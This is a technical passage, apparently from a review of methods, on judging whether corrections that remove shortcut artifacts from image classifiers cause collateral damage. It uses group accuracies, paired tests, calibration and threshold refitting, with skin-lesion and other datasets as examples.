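A network can also gain accuracy from an artifact's absence whenever that absence is correlated with a label, although we have assumed so far that it can't. In the worked example, 90% of the images without the artifact belong to class B, so the best classifier subtracts 2.2 from the log-odds of A when the artifact is missing.

If an artifact appears on a share *s*A of class A and a share *s*B of class B, its absence changes the log-odds of A by ln[(1 − *s*A)/(1 − *s*B)]. This change is small for rare artifacts. If 5% of class A images and no class B images have the artifact, its presence identifies an image as class A, but its absence lowers the log-odds of A by only 0.05.

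The table shows results for the original model and both corrections on the artifact-free subset of the worked example. The last row is for an ideal version of P-ClArC.

| Model | Accuracy | Class-mean accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8% | 65.3% | 0.88 |
| Clean correction | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.88 |
| Harmful correction | 82.3% | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| Ideal projection | 91.8% | 65.3% | 0.88 |

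The clean correction lowers accuracy on artifact-free images by 11.8 points, and none of that drop is damage. The original model did well on this subset because it nearly always recognises class B images without the artifact, which make up nine in ten of the subset. As on the full test set, the harmful correction has the smaller drop. Accuracy averaged over the two classes ranks the corrections correctly, with the clean one gaining 14.7 points and the harmful one losing 15.3.

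Real networks also use a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. All malignant images and 52.5% of benign ones lack a patch, so if training gives both classes equal weight, as Rieger and colleagues' did, an unpatched lesion has a 66% chance of being malignant based on the missing patch alone. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, the ordinary network correctly classified 96.5% of the patched benign images but only 55.9% of the unpatched ones. Bekkemoen and Langseth found that their uncorrected model was no better than chance on benign lesions once they had removed the patches.

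In the same 2023 experiments, CDEP raised accuracy on unpatched benign lesions to 72.1% and lowered it on malignant ones from 79.6% to 62.2%. Given the collection's mix of classes, this raises overall accuracy on the unpatched subset from about 60% to 70%, but the mean of the two class accuracies falls from 67.8% to 67.2%. So raw accuracy on artifact-free images can also rise by ten points even when the network has become no better at telling the two classes apart.

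For the projections that Bareeva and colleagues tested, any loss of accuracy on artifact-free images is damage. P-ClArC makes the later layers treat every image as one without the artifact, whereas the clean correction deletes the artifact's contribution. An ideal projection would therefore leave the network's output on artifact-free images unchanged, including whatever the network infers from the artifact's absence. The artifacts were probably also too rare for their absence to be informative, since all the accuracies reported for ISIC2019 images with artifacts are consistent with a group of only 56 test images.

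When a correction deletes the artifact's contribution, a fall in raw accuracy on the artifact-free subset should not count as damage. A fall in class-mean accuracy on that subset should, provided that the classes are equally common or that training gave them equal weight. Otherwise, class-mean accuracy can also mislead. Suppose that malignant and benign lesions differ by a measurement as informative as *x*, and that a network is trained on the ISIC images without reweighting. For an unpatched lesion, the network would start from an 18.4% chance of malignancy before a clean correction and a 10.5% chance after it. Class-mean accuracy on the unpatched images would then fall from 72.0% to 65.8% because the corrected network needs more evidence to predict cancer, even though it can recognise cancer as well as before. AUROC avoids this problem because the absence of the patch adds the same amount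 to the score of every image in the subset, which cannot change their order. The AUROC column in Rieger and colleagues' table is therefore a better guide to damage than the F1 column.

A correction that acts only when a detector finds the artifact, like the one Bareeva and colleagues propose, hardly affects artifact-free images by design. Accuracy on those images therefore won't reflect any harm the correction does to images with the artifact.

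### Artifact-free cases may be a different kind of case

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patched images in the ISIC collection, which make up half of the benign lesions, to a study of moles in children. Besides having patches, these images come from different patients, cameras and clinics than the other images, and a mole on a child is very unlikely to be cancer.

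Nauta and colleagues found that their ordinary network recognised 99.9% of patched benign lesions and 53.7% of unpatched ones, a gap of 46 points. They then painted artificial skin over the patches, using a second network trained to fill in missing parts of an image, and recognition of the patched lesions fell to 78.8%. The patch therefore accounted for about 21 points of the gap, and the other 25 remained. They also trained a new network on images with the patches painted out. It recognised 99.3% of the benign test lesions whose patches had been painted over, but only 58.6% of those that had never had a patch.

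The painted areas could be a new artifact, since only benign images had them in training. Nauta and colleagues checked this by painting over random areas of unpatched images. This raised the share of benign images that the new network recognised from 58.6% to 63.2%, a small effect next to a gap of 41 points.

The 2023 experiments give less clear evidence. Networks trained to ignore the patch still classified about 99% of the patched benign images correctly, and the paper suggests that these lesions are easier because they appear at a smaller scale. But when the researchers replaced the patches with a plain average colour, accuracy fell to 62.2%, 81.6% and 82.5% for the three networks tested, and these figures varied by 10 to 17 points between runs. The networks were evidently still using the patch to some extent, so their 99% accuracy does not show how easy the lesions are.

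The accuracy gap between cases with and without the artifact does not measure the shortcut gain. For Nauta and colleagues' network, using that gap would have overstated the effect of the patch by a factor of about two. Comparing accuracy before and after a correction on the same artifact-free images is still fair, but the result holds only for images of that kind. Hard lesions lie closer to the network's decision boundary, where a small disturbance flips more answers, so accuracy may fall more on them than on typical cases. A correction could also ruin the network's ability to recognise moles in children while barely changing its accuracy on the "no patches" images.

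### Artifacts left in the "clean" subset

An artifact-free subset can still contain artifacts that the search missed. The colour filter that Rieger and colleagues used could miss a patch close to skin colour. Nauta and colleagues reused the resulting outlines and had to enlarge them before painting because some did not cover the whole patch.

Missing a few artifacts can badly distort accuracy on the "artifact-free" subset because the missed cases fall mostly in one class. Suppose the search in the worked example misses one artifact in ten. Most artifacts are on class A images, and few class A images lack one, so 47% of the class A images in the subset still have the artifact. The original model gets nearly all of those right, which raises its class-mean accuracy on the subset from 65.3% to 80.6%. The clean correction scores 80%, so it appears to have achieved nothing. If the search misses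 one in five, the original model scores 85.9%, and the same correction appears to have done about six points of damage.

| Share of artifacts missed | Original model, class-mean accuracy | Clean correction | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3% | 80.0% | +14.7 |
| 10% | 80.6% | 80.0% | −0.6 |
| 20% | 85.9% | 80.0% | −5.9 |

Error rates of about this size are realistic. The detectors that Bareeva and colleagues trained to recognise the three ISIC2019 artifacts classified between 91.8% and 100% of held-out images correctly, depending on the network and the artifact.

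The subset can also contain a different artifact that nobody was looking for. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion they believe to be cancerous. In a rough count, they found rulers or similar scales in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, and their networks had learned to use them, including the one trained with CDEP. By these figures, an image with a ruler has about a 23% chance of being malignant, compared with 10.5% for images overall. Nauta and colleagues found that painting over ruler markings lowered the predicted probability of cancer in a few images.

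If a projection aimed at the patches also weakens the network's response to rulers, accuracy on the "no patches" images will fall. AUROC will fall too, because rulers affect how the network ranks images within that subset. The team would count this as damage, although the network has only lost a second shortcut. Manually checking the supposedly artifact-free images that only the original model classified correctly can help detect this. If many of them contain the same ruler, pen mark or leftover patch edge, the drop is at least partly a loss of shortcut gains.

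## What do per-class and per-group accuracies show?

Accuracy on the artifact-free images averages over benign and malignant lesions, so it can hide a correction that helps one kind and harms the other. Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of label and artifact status across the whole test set shows these changes. This requires no new images, only a record of which images contain the artifact.

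### Total accuracy as a sum over groups

Accuracy on any test set is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups:

accuracy = Σ (share of group *g*) × (accuracy on group *g*).

A correction changes each group's accuracy but not its share of the test cases, so the change in total accuracy is the sum of each group's change multiplied by its share. In the worked example, 90% of the test cases are aligned. The clean correction lowers accuracy on them from 98.4% to 80%, which lowers total accuracy by 0.9 × 18.4 = 16.6 points. It raises accuracy on the conflicting cases from 32.1% to 80%, which raises total accuracy by only 0.1 × 47.9 = 4.8 points. Total accuracy therefore falls by 11.8 points.

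Per-class accuracy would not show any of this. Each class contains nine aligned cases for every conflicting one, so both classes fall from 91.8% to 80%. These differences show up only when each class is also split by artifact status.

The other corrections to the same model leave different traces:

| Correction | Aligned cases | Conflicting cases | Shared-correlation test set | Mean of the two groups |
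|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 32.1% | 91.8% | 65.3% |
| Artifact removed (clean) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Artifact removed, real evidence weakened | 65.3% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Real evidence destroyed, artifact kept | 90.4% | 9.6% | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Answers made independent of the artifact across all cases | 54.9% | 94.1% | 58.8% | 74.5% |

When a correction removes the artifact, accuracy falls on aligned cases and rises on conflicting cases until the two are equal. When it destroys the real evidence and leaves the artifact, accuracy falls on both. When it overshoots, so that the artifact counts against the class it used to favour, accuracy ends up higher on conflicting cases than on aligned ones.

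A fall on the conflicting cases is the clearest sign of damage. In those cases the artifact pushes the model towards a wrong label, so removing it cannot by itself make a right answer wrong. If accuracy on them falls by more than chance explains, the model has lost something else, either real evidence or a second shortcut. A fall on the aligned cases could be damage or lost shortcut gain.

Equal accuracy in the two groups also doesn't prove that the real evidence was left intact. In the third row of the table, both groups are at 65.3%, well below the 80% of a model trained without the shortcut.

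*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a result close to the clean pattern on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the type of bird is correlated with a land or water background. The method looks for training images that conflict with the background shortcut and retrains the network with more weight on them. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the two common groups each lost between one and two points. If one test case in twenty were conflicting, and the conflicting cases together had gained as much as the worst group did, total accuracy would have risen or fallen by less than a point. The result comes from a single training run on one dataset, and retraining, unlike post-hoc removal, can teach a network new features.

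Group accuracies may also get closer without becoming equal. One reason is that part of the shortcut remains. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced the activations at a visual cue's position with activations from the same picture without the cue, one layer at a time. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because the cue's influence had spread beyond its original position. A correction confined to that position can therefore come too late in the network to work.

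The other reason is that the groups may not be equally hard. The patched skin lesions are probably easier to classify than the unpatched ones, so even a perfectly corrected network would still be more accurate on the patched benign images than on the unpatched images.

### The corrected skin-lesion network, group by group

Bekkemoen and Langseth's correction looked like a case of lost shortcut gain, because class-mean accuracy fell from 0.815 to 0.799 on all test images but rose from 0.702 to 0.721 on the unpatched ones. They also report recall, which here is the accuracy on malignant images, and it fell from 0.904 to 0.798. These figures are enough to work out the accuracy of every group.

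1. Class-mean accuracy is the average of the malignant and the benign accuracy. On all images, benign accuracy was therefore 2 × 0.815 − 0.904 = 72.6% before the correction and 2 × 0.799 − 0.798 = 80.0% after it.

2. The same sum for the unpatched images gives 50.0% before and 64.4% after. The 50% agrees with the paper's remark that the uncorrected model sorted these images at random.

3. Patched images make up 47.5% of the benign ones, so accuracy on them was (72.6 − 0.525 × 50.0)/0.475 = 97.6% before, and by the same calculation about 97% after.

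Whole numbers of images that fit the published precision and recall are:

| Group | Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patched | 461 | 450 (97.6%) | 449 (97.4%) |
| Benign, unpatched | 508 | 254 (50.0%) | 327 (64.4%) |
| Malignant | 114 | 103 (90.4%) | 91 (79.8%) |

The drop came from the malignant lesions, of which the corrected network missed 12 more. Accuracy hardly changed on the patched images, where the patch had indicated the correct class. Total accuracy rose from 74.5% to 80.1% because the network classified 73 more of the unpatched benign lesions correctly.

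Class-mean accuracy fell on the test set with patched images and rose on the one without them, although the changes within each group were the same. The malignant class makes up half of the score in both, and its fall lowers the score by 5.3 points. Without the patched images, the unpatched benign images make up the other half, and their improvement adds 7.2 points. With the patched images included, the unpatched ones make up only 26% of the score, and the same improvement adds 3.8 points. Neither version of the test is wrong, but the sign of the change depends on how many easy, unchanging images share a class with the ones that improved.

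Accuracy on malignant lesions may have fallen because the network lost its shortcut gain. The original network may have treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, which would explain why it classified half of the unpatched benign lesions as malignant. Removing this shortcut should lower accuracy on malignant lesions and raise it on unpatched benign ones, as happened here. But the brief fine-tuning may also have made the network less likely to predict cancer for reasons unrelated to the patch. That would amount to moving the decision threshold and would produce the same two changes. A third possibility is that the correction weakened features the network needs to recognise cancer.

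A rough calculation can't settle how much of the fall was damage. Suppose the network's scores for unpatched benign and malignant lesions follow two bell curves of equal width, like *x* in the worked example. The accuracies then correspond to curves 1.30 standard deviations apart before the correction and 1.20 apart afterwards. With 114 malignant images, the difference between the two distances has a standard error of about 0.2, so the data are compatible with either no damage or a moderate amount.

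The nearly constant accuracy on patched images is harder to reconcile with complete removal of the shortcut. When Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches, recognition of the same kind of lesion fell by 21 points. Bekkemoen and Langseth checked how much the network focused on the patches, using several methods that mark the image regions important to a prediction. Grad-CAM put 22% of the importance on the patches before the correction and 7% after it. Another method, which uses the gradients of the output with respect to the pixels, put 15% there before and 11% after. The network probably still used the patches a little. The general shift towards "benign" may also have kept the network from misclassifying some patched lesions.

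### When a correction trades one error for another

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* reports group accuracies for several methods on the same skin images, averaged over three training runs. Its best method penalizes the network's sensitivity to the patch and also trains on altered patches, chosen at each step to be as misleading as possible. The last column below is the mean accuracy of the two unpatched groups.

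| Method | Benign, unpatched | Benign, patched | Malignant | Mean, unpatched groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Gradient penalty alone | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Combined method | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Group DRO | 72.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 68.3% |

CDEP's loss on malignant lesions cancelled its gain on unpatched benign ones. In a clinic, that would mean fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. The gradient penalty lost slightly more than it gained. Only the combined method gained noticeably more on one group (14 points) than it lost on the other (9 points), and even this advantage is uncertain. Accuracy on malignant lesions varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.6 points for ordinary training and 4.1 for the combined method, so a difference of 2.2 points in the mean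 could easily be chance.

The smaller accuracy gap between unpatched benign and malignant lesions may mean, as the paper concludes, that the combined method depends less on the patch, but any general shift towards predicting "benign" also narrows the gap. Under the bell-curve assumption, moving the ordinary network's threshold would bring accuracy in both groups to about 69%, almost exactly the combined method's result.

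CDEP did better in Rieger and colleagues' own experiments. The 2023 paper attributes this to their use of other metrics and a network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas its own networks were trained only on the skin images. This is plausible, because a pretrained network already has general visual features it can use when a penalty discourages it from relying on the patch.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives the most weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. It lowered accuracy on the patched benign lesions from 96.5% to 63.2%, below its accuracy on the unpatched ones. This reversal is the pattern of an over-correction, and it is more striking because the patched lesions are probably easier to classify. However, accuracy on the patched benign lesions varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points.

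### Average-group and worst-group accuracy

Comparing three or four group accuracies for every candidate correction is tedious, so researchers often summarize them in one number. *Average-group accuracy* is the plain mean of the group accuracies, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of them. Delzer and Bender argue for using both instead of ordinary accuracy, which depends mostly on the common groups, where the shortcut helps.

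Overall accuracy can be much higher than average-group and worst-group accuracy, as it was for their own uncorrected models. In a synthetic dataset called Squares, the task is to judge whether a small square is dark or bright, and background brightness is the shortcut. In the symmetric version, 98% of the training and validation images are aligned. The uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but its average-group accuracy was 49.7% and its worst-group accuracy was zero.

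With two classes and an artifact that is either present or absent, average-group accuracy is the accuracy the model would have on a test set in which all four groups are equally common. A team whose ordinary test set contains cases from every group can therefore estimate the shortcut gain and the collateral damage without collecting new data, by weighting the groups equally. This is impossible for the ISIC data, which has no images of malignant lesions with a patch, so an average over the three existing groups leaves out the most dangerous group. The 2023 paper's "average accuracy" of 77.3% for ordinary training is such an average, and a third of its weight goes to patched benign images, which were never the problem.

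Delzer and Bender tested projection (P-ClArC) on nine versions of five datasets. Unlike the plain projection that Bareeva and colleagues tested, theirs included a brief fine-tuning of the network afterwards, for at most 25 passes through the data. Average-group accuracy improved in all nine cases, and so did worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset (shortcut) | Average group, before → after | Worst group, before → after |
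|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% → 78.6% | 1.8% → 37.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% → 85.2% | 12.0% → 63.0% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric (strength of a watermark) | 51.3% → 65.9% | 7.3% → 27.6% |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 59.4% → 65.6% | 1.0% → 14.3% |
| Blond hair, symmetric (gender) | 72.7% → 74.4% | 38.2% → 38.8% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% → 77.1% | 40.6% → 55.8% |
| Tissue samples, symmetric (colour cast of the hospital) | 55.3% → 72.1% | 9.2% → 62.6% |
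| Tissue samples, asymmetric | 75.4% → 81.5% | 42.1% → 65.3% |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5% → 76.6% | 48.1% → 66.7% |

(In the asymmetric versions, the artifact appears in about half the examples of one class and almost none of the other.) These results are much better than the collapses that Bareeva and colleagues found, but the two can't be compared directly, because the later layers could adapt to the projected activations during fine-tuning, and Delzer and Bender chose the layer and the other settings by average-group accuracy on validation data.

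Average-group and worst-group accuracy can hide differences between classes. On symmetric Squares, average-group accuracy rose to 78.6%, but the worst group reached only 37.3%. Plots of the corrected network suggest that the two common groups stayed close to 100%. If so, the other rare group was at about 77%, which means that after the projection, rare-group accuracy was about twice as high for one class as for the other.

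Worst-group accuracy can rise with almost no overall improvement. Another method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. The researchers tested it on asymmetric Squares, using group labels they assigned by hand from clusters in plots of the network's explanations. Worst-group accuracy rose from 12.0% to 45.2%, while average-group accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 68.8%. The other groups together lost nearly as much accuracy as the rare group gained, and one of the common groups became the weakest. Almost all of the hand-assigned labels were correct, so Delzer and Bender suspect that the difference from their run with true labels is due to random variation in training.

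Average-group accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can rise while accuracy in the worst group falls. On symmetric blond hair, the same method raised the average by 0.4 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4. Which change matters more depends on how harmful errors are in each group, and the average weights all groups equally. It is safest to check each group for damage and use averages only to rank corrections.

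### The Ablation Gap

Another way to summarise the groups is to compare how much each of them loses when one removes the artifact direction. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, call their version the Ablation Gap. They estimate the direction *w* as the difference between the average activations of images with and without the attribute, scaled to length one, and remove it from each activation *z*:

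*z̃* = *z* − ⟨*z*, *w*⟩*w*.

They measure the accuracy drop that this projection causes in a group *R* of images related to the shortcut and in a group *U* of unrelated images. The Ablation Gap is |drop in *R* − drop in *U*|.

The largest gap Deng and colleagues mention is 55.5 points, for a network that recognises blond hair in portraits, with being male as the shortcut attribute. The network was trained with JTT ("just train twice"), which gives extra weight to images that an earlier network got wrong. Deng and colleagues warn against reading this gap as proof that the network exploits gender. The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the removed component had been helping or hurting accuracy on that group. A positive drop in *R* would mean it had been helping, and a negative drop would mean it had been hurting. Their plot shows only the gap, so even they can't tell which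 happened.

In the worked example, the measure also fails to distinguish a clean correction from one that weakens the real evidence. If *R* is the aligned cases and *U* the conflicting ones, the clean correction has drops of 18.4 and −47.9 points, and a gap of 66.3. The correction that also weakens the real evidence has drops of 33.1 and −33.2, and the same gap. The gap equals the difference between the two group accuracies before the projection minus the same difference after it, so damage that lowers both groups equally cancels out. The over-correction has the largest gap, 105.5, while the correction that destroys the real evidence has a gap of only 14.5. If *R* and *U* were instead the images with and without the artifact, the gap would be zero for every correction in the example, because both sets contain the same mixture of aligned and conflicting cases.

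The paper also acknowledges a problem with the direction itself. Averaging over all images mixes the attribute with the class whenever the two are correlated. Men are rare among the blond people in that dataset, so the "male" direction is partly a "not blond" direction, and projecting it out may lower accuracy for that reason alone.

The Ablation Gap is more convincing when other evidence agrees with it. Deng and colleagues put a watermark on half of the ImageNet training images. They trained one network normally and another with a penalty that pulls the average activations with and without the watermark together within each class. The penalty reduced the Ablation Gap from 16.1 points to 0.1. It also raised accuracy on a test with watermarks from 52.6% to 75.6% and left accuracy on clean images at 76.0%. These two accuracies measure the practical effect directly, without relying on the gap.

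### Sampling error in small groups

The groups most informative about damage are usually the smallest, so their accuracies are imprecise. Suppose a test set contains 50 conflicting cases and a model gets 60% of them right. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 6.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, either way, from 46% to 74%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 370 conflicting cases.

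Some published group accuracies are based on very few test images. The rarest group in Delzer and Bender's follicle dataset has 117 images. They test on 10% of the data, so that group has about 12 test images, and each image accounts for about 8 percentage points of the group's accuracy. Four of the five corrections they tried have the same worst-group accuracy on this dataset, 66.7%, which is what 8 correct answers out of 12 would give.

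Their validation sets are smaller still, with two images per rare group in every dataset except the follicles. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A poor model that is right 30% of the time gets both images right 9% of the time, and if a team tries 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 85%. For blond hair in the asymmetric version, for example, Delzer and Bender got the highest validation accuracy when they projected after the first layer, but the highest accuracy on the large test set when they projected after the sixth. They consider this unreliable selection their greatest difficulty with projection. A drop in test accuracy may therefore reflect a badly chosen layer, when a better choice would have done less harm.

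Worst-group accuracy has an additional bias, because the lowest of several noisy figures tends to be too low. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of four groups of 50 test cases, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 63%. In the 2023 skin-lesion experiments, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 58.5% over the runs, although no single group averaged below 63.2%, because the worst group was not the same in every run.

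A comparison before and after a correction need not carry the full sampling error, because both models answer the same test cases. The error depends on how often their answers differ. If the original model gets 30 of the 50 conflicting cases right and the corrected one gets 38, their separate confidence intervals overlap, but a paired test can still detect a difference. One such test, McNemar's test, uses only the cases that exactly one of the models gets right. If the correction made no difference on average, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either model.

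If the corrected model fixed 9 cases and broke 1, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If it fixed 20 and broke 12, the probability is about 22%. The accuracies are 60% and 76% either way, so readers can't run this test if a paper reports only group accuracies. The two counts would be easy to add.

On the malignant lesions in Bekkemoen and Langseth's test set, the corrected network got 12 fewer right than the original, which had missed 11. If the corrected network fixed all 11 of those errors, it made 23 new ones, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If it fixed none and made 12 new ones, the probability is 0.05%. The fall is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, though chance can't be ruled out. The improvement on unpatched benign lesions is far more certain, because 73 more correct answers out of 508 would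 be very improbable by chance, however the errors overlapped.

A paired test doesn't identify the cause of a change, and its result applies only to the two networks tested. Training from a different random start could produce a network with different strengths, and the spread between runs in the 2023 experiments is as large as many of the effects corrections are supposed to have. For post-hoc removal, the best design is to apply the same correction to several independently trained networks and compare each with its own original, group by group.

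## What do changes in confidence and threshold show?

Accuracy, even measured group by group, depends only on which side of the decision threshold each case falls, so it contains less information than the scores. If a correction shifts every score by the same amount, accuracy on one class can collapse although every useful feature is still there. Moving the threshold restores the accuracy in that case, but no threshold will restore it if the correction destroyed evidence.

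### Calibration, intercept and slope

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the images it gives a 70% probability of being class A do belong to A. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) note in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that a model that always predicts the overall share of A is calibrated but useless. Calibration therefore has to be considered alongside a measure of how well the scores separate the classes, such as AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it.

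*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts miscalibration into one number. One sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual share of class A, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. ECE doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. A regression of the true label on the model's log-odds does:

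log-odds of the true label = *a* + *b* × (model's log-odds).

A calibrated model has intercept *a* = 0 and slope *b* = 1. A positive intercept means that the model's log-odds for class A are too low by a constant amount. A slope below 1 means that the log-odds are too extreme, so the model is overconfident, and a slope of 0 means that they carry no information about the class.

Recalibrating a model with an intercept and a positive slope does not change its AUROC. More generally, *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, states that any one-to-one recalibration function preserves the model's ability to separate the classes.

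### What a clean removal does to the scores

In the worked example, the original model's log-odds are 1.68*x* + 2.2 for images with the artifact and 1.68*x* − 2.2 for images without it. The clean correction leaves 1.68*x* for both. A *stratum* is all the images with the same artifact status, and we fit the regression separately in each stratum.

1. On the shared-correlation test set, the artifact still predicts the class, so the true log-odds are 1.68*x* + 2.2 with the artifact and 1.68*x* − 2.2 without it. The regression finds a slope of 1 and intercepts of +2.2 and −2.2.

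2. On a balanced test set, the artifact predicts nothing. The true log-odds are 1.68*x*, and both intercepts are zero.

3. If the correction has also weakened the real evidence, moving the class means of *x* from ±0.84 to ±0.39, the true log-odds on balanced data are only 0.79*x*. The model still outputs 1.68*x*, so the slope is 0.79/1.68 = 0.47. AUROC within each stratum falls from 0.88 to 0.71.

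| Model | Intercepts, shared-correlation set (with / without artifact) | Intercepts, balanced set | Slope | AUROC within a stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 0 | −2.2 / +2.2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Clean correction | +2.2 / −2.2 | 0 / 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Artifact removed, real evidence weakened | +2.2 / −2.2 | 0 / 0 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Real evidence destroyed, artifact kept | +2.2 / −2.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

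The intercepts are the same for all three corrections, so the damage shows only in the slope and the AUROC. The original model is calibrated on its source data but badly miscalibrated on balanced data. Kina and Petersen observed this on a balanced set of chest X-rays, where a classifier was overconfident about pneumothorax when a drain was visible and underconfident when it wasn't. Their remedy adjusts each score from the disease rate π of its stratum to a common rate π*. In log-odds, their formula adds the log-odds of π* and subtracts those of π. For the example's images with the artifact, going from 90% to 50% subtracts 2.2, which is the clean correction.

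Pooling the strata hides these calibration errors. On the shared-correlation test set, the corrected model gives class A an average probability of 68% on images with the artifact, although 90% of them belong to that class. On images without the artifact, it overestimates the probability of class A by the same 22 points. Together, the errors cancel at every score, so the ECE is zero.

AUROC should also be computed separately within each stratum. The original model's AUROC over the whole shared-correlation test set is 0.97, because the artifact helps the model rank images that have it above images that don't. The clean correction lowers this figure to 0.88, and the whole drop is lost shortcut gain. AUROC over all cases is therefore a poor guide to robustness. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, found evidence of this when it compared rules for deciding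 when to stop training on six of the datasets. On average, stopping at the highest overall AUROC left worst-group accuracy 8.4 points below the best achievable, while stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class left it 1.8 points below.

Pooled calibration becomes informative when there are several test sets in which the correlation differs in strength. The clean model is calibrated on all of them, while the original model is calibrated only on the one that matches its training data. Wald and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with normally distributed features. If such a classifier is calibrated on more than twice as many datasets as there are spurious features, and the datasets differ enough, its weights on the spurious features must be zero.

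The regression can't be fitted to the patched skin-lesion images, because none of them are malignant. For an unpatched lesion, a clean removal should lower the log-odds of cancer by 0.65 without changing the slope, because the starting chance of malignancy falls from 18.4% to 10.5%. The group accuracies of Bekkemoen and Langseth's corrected network correspond to a shift of about 0.57 if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. That is close to the prediction, but with only 114 malignant images the match could be luck.

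### When the signature misleads

The calculation assumes that the real evidence and the artifact are independent within each class. This assumption fails if the artifact covers part of the evidence, or if images with the artifact show different patients. Suppose that class A images with the artifact are harder, with an average *x* of 0.30, compared with 0.84 for the others. After a clean correction, the regression in that stratum gives an intercept of 2.5 and a slope of 0.68. The slope suggests damage, but the correction removed only the artifact's contribution. Comparing AUROC within the stratum before and after the correction avoids this mistake, because a clean correction doesn't change AUROC there.

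The assumption may well not hold for real artifacts. A patient with a chest drain is already being treated, so the collapsed lung may look different. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a pretrained medical image model, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on aligned cases and rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on conflicting ones. In the worked example, the two AUROCs would end at the same value. Either the recalibration overshot or the conflicting cases in that test set were easier.

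A slope below 1 can also come from scores that are too large. Networks are often overconfident without any shortcut, so the original model's slope is a better baseline than the ideal value of 1. A slope of 1 doesn't rule out damage. Refitting the last layer after a damaging correction shrinks the weights to suit the weaker evidence and returns the slope to 1, so only AUROC shows the loss.

### Why one class can seem to collapse

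Training sets a fixed threshold in a network's final layer to suit the activations the network produces at the time. Removing a feature can shift scores toward one side of that threshold, as projection does in the worked example. An ideal version of P-ClArC treats every image as if it had no artifact, so the log-odds become 1.68*x* − 2.2 for all images, and the model chooses class A only if *x* exceeds 1.31. It then recognises 32% of class A and 98% of class B, and accuracy on the shared-correlation test set drops from 91.8% to 65.3%.

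No evidence has disappeared, and AUROC within each stratum is still 0.88. Moving the threshold by 2.2 brings accuracy to 80%, the same as after the clean correction. Of the 26.5-point drop, 11.8 points are lost shortcut gain and the other 14.7 come from a misplaced threshold. Something similar may explain part of the collapse that Bareeva and colleagues saw when projection made a network classify nearly every lesion as a mole. Their tables report accuracy and F1, which can't distinguish a misplaced threshold from destroyed features.

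Moving the threshold can also produce large improvements. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiplied each class's score by a constant in ordinarily trained networks, without further training. With two classes, this is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. They chose the constants using validation images with group labels. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 82.8%. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the training data, reached 88.4%, and 89.7% with the same scaling. Scaling both methods reduced group DRO's lead over ordinary training from 54 points to 7, so most of its apparent benefit came from where the threshold was.

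A correction that raises worst-group accuracy may have done little more than make the model predict the rare class more often, which would also produce more wrong predictions of that class. *Change is Hard* found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that for at least one class a smaller share of their predictions was right. According to the paper, this could be alarming in medical diagnosis.

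### Re-fitting before comparing

The remedy is to give every model the threshold that suits it before comparing accuracies.

1. Divide balanced data into a part for fitting and a part for testing.

2. For the original and the corrected model, fit one intercept and one slope on the fitting part, and re-fit the threshold there too.

3. Compare accuracy on the test part, and AUROC within each stratum.

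In the worked example, three models with the same balanced accuracy turn out to be quite different:

| Model | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, best single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| Clean correction | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Ideal projection | 65.3% | 80.0% |
| Artifact removed, real evidence weakened | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Real evidence destroyed, artifact kept | 50.0% | 50.0% |

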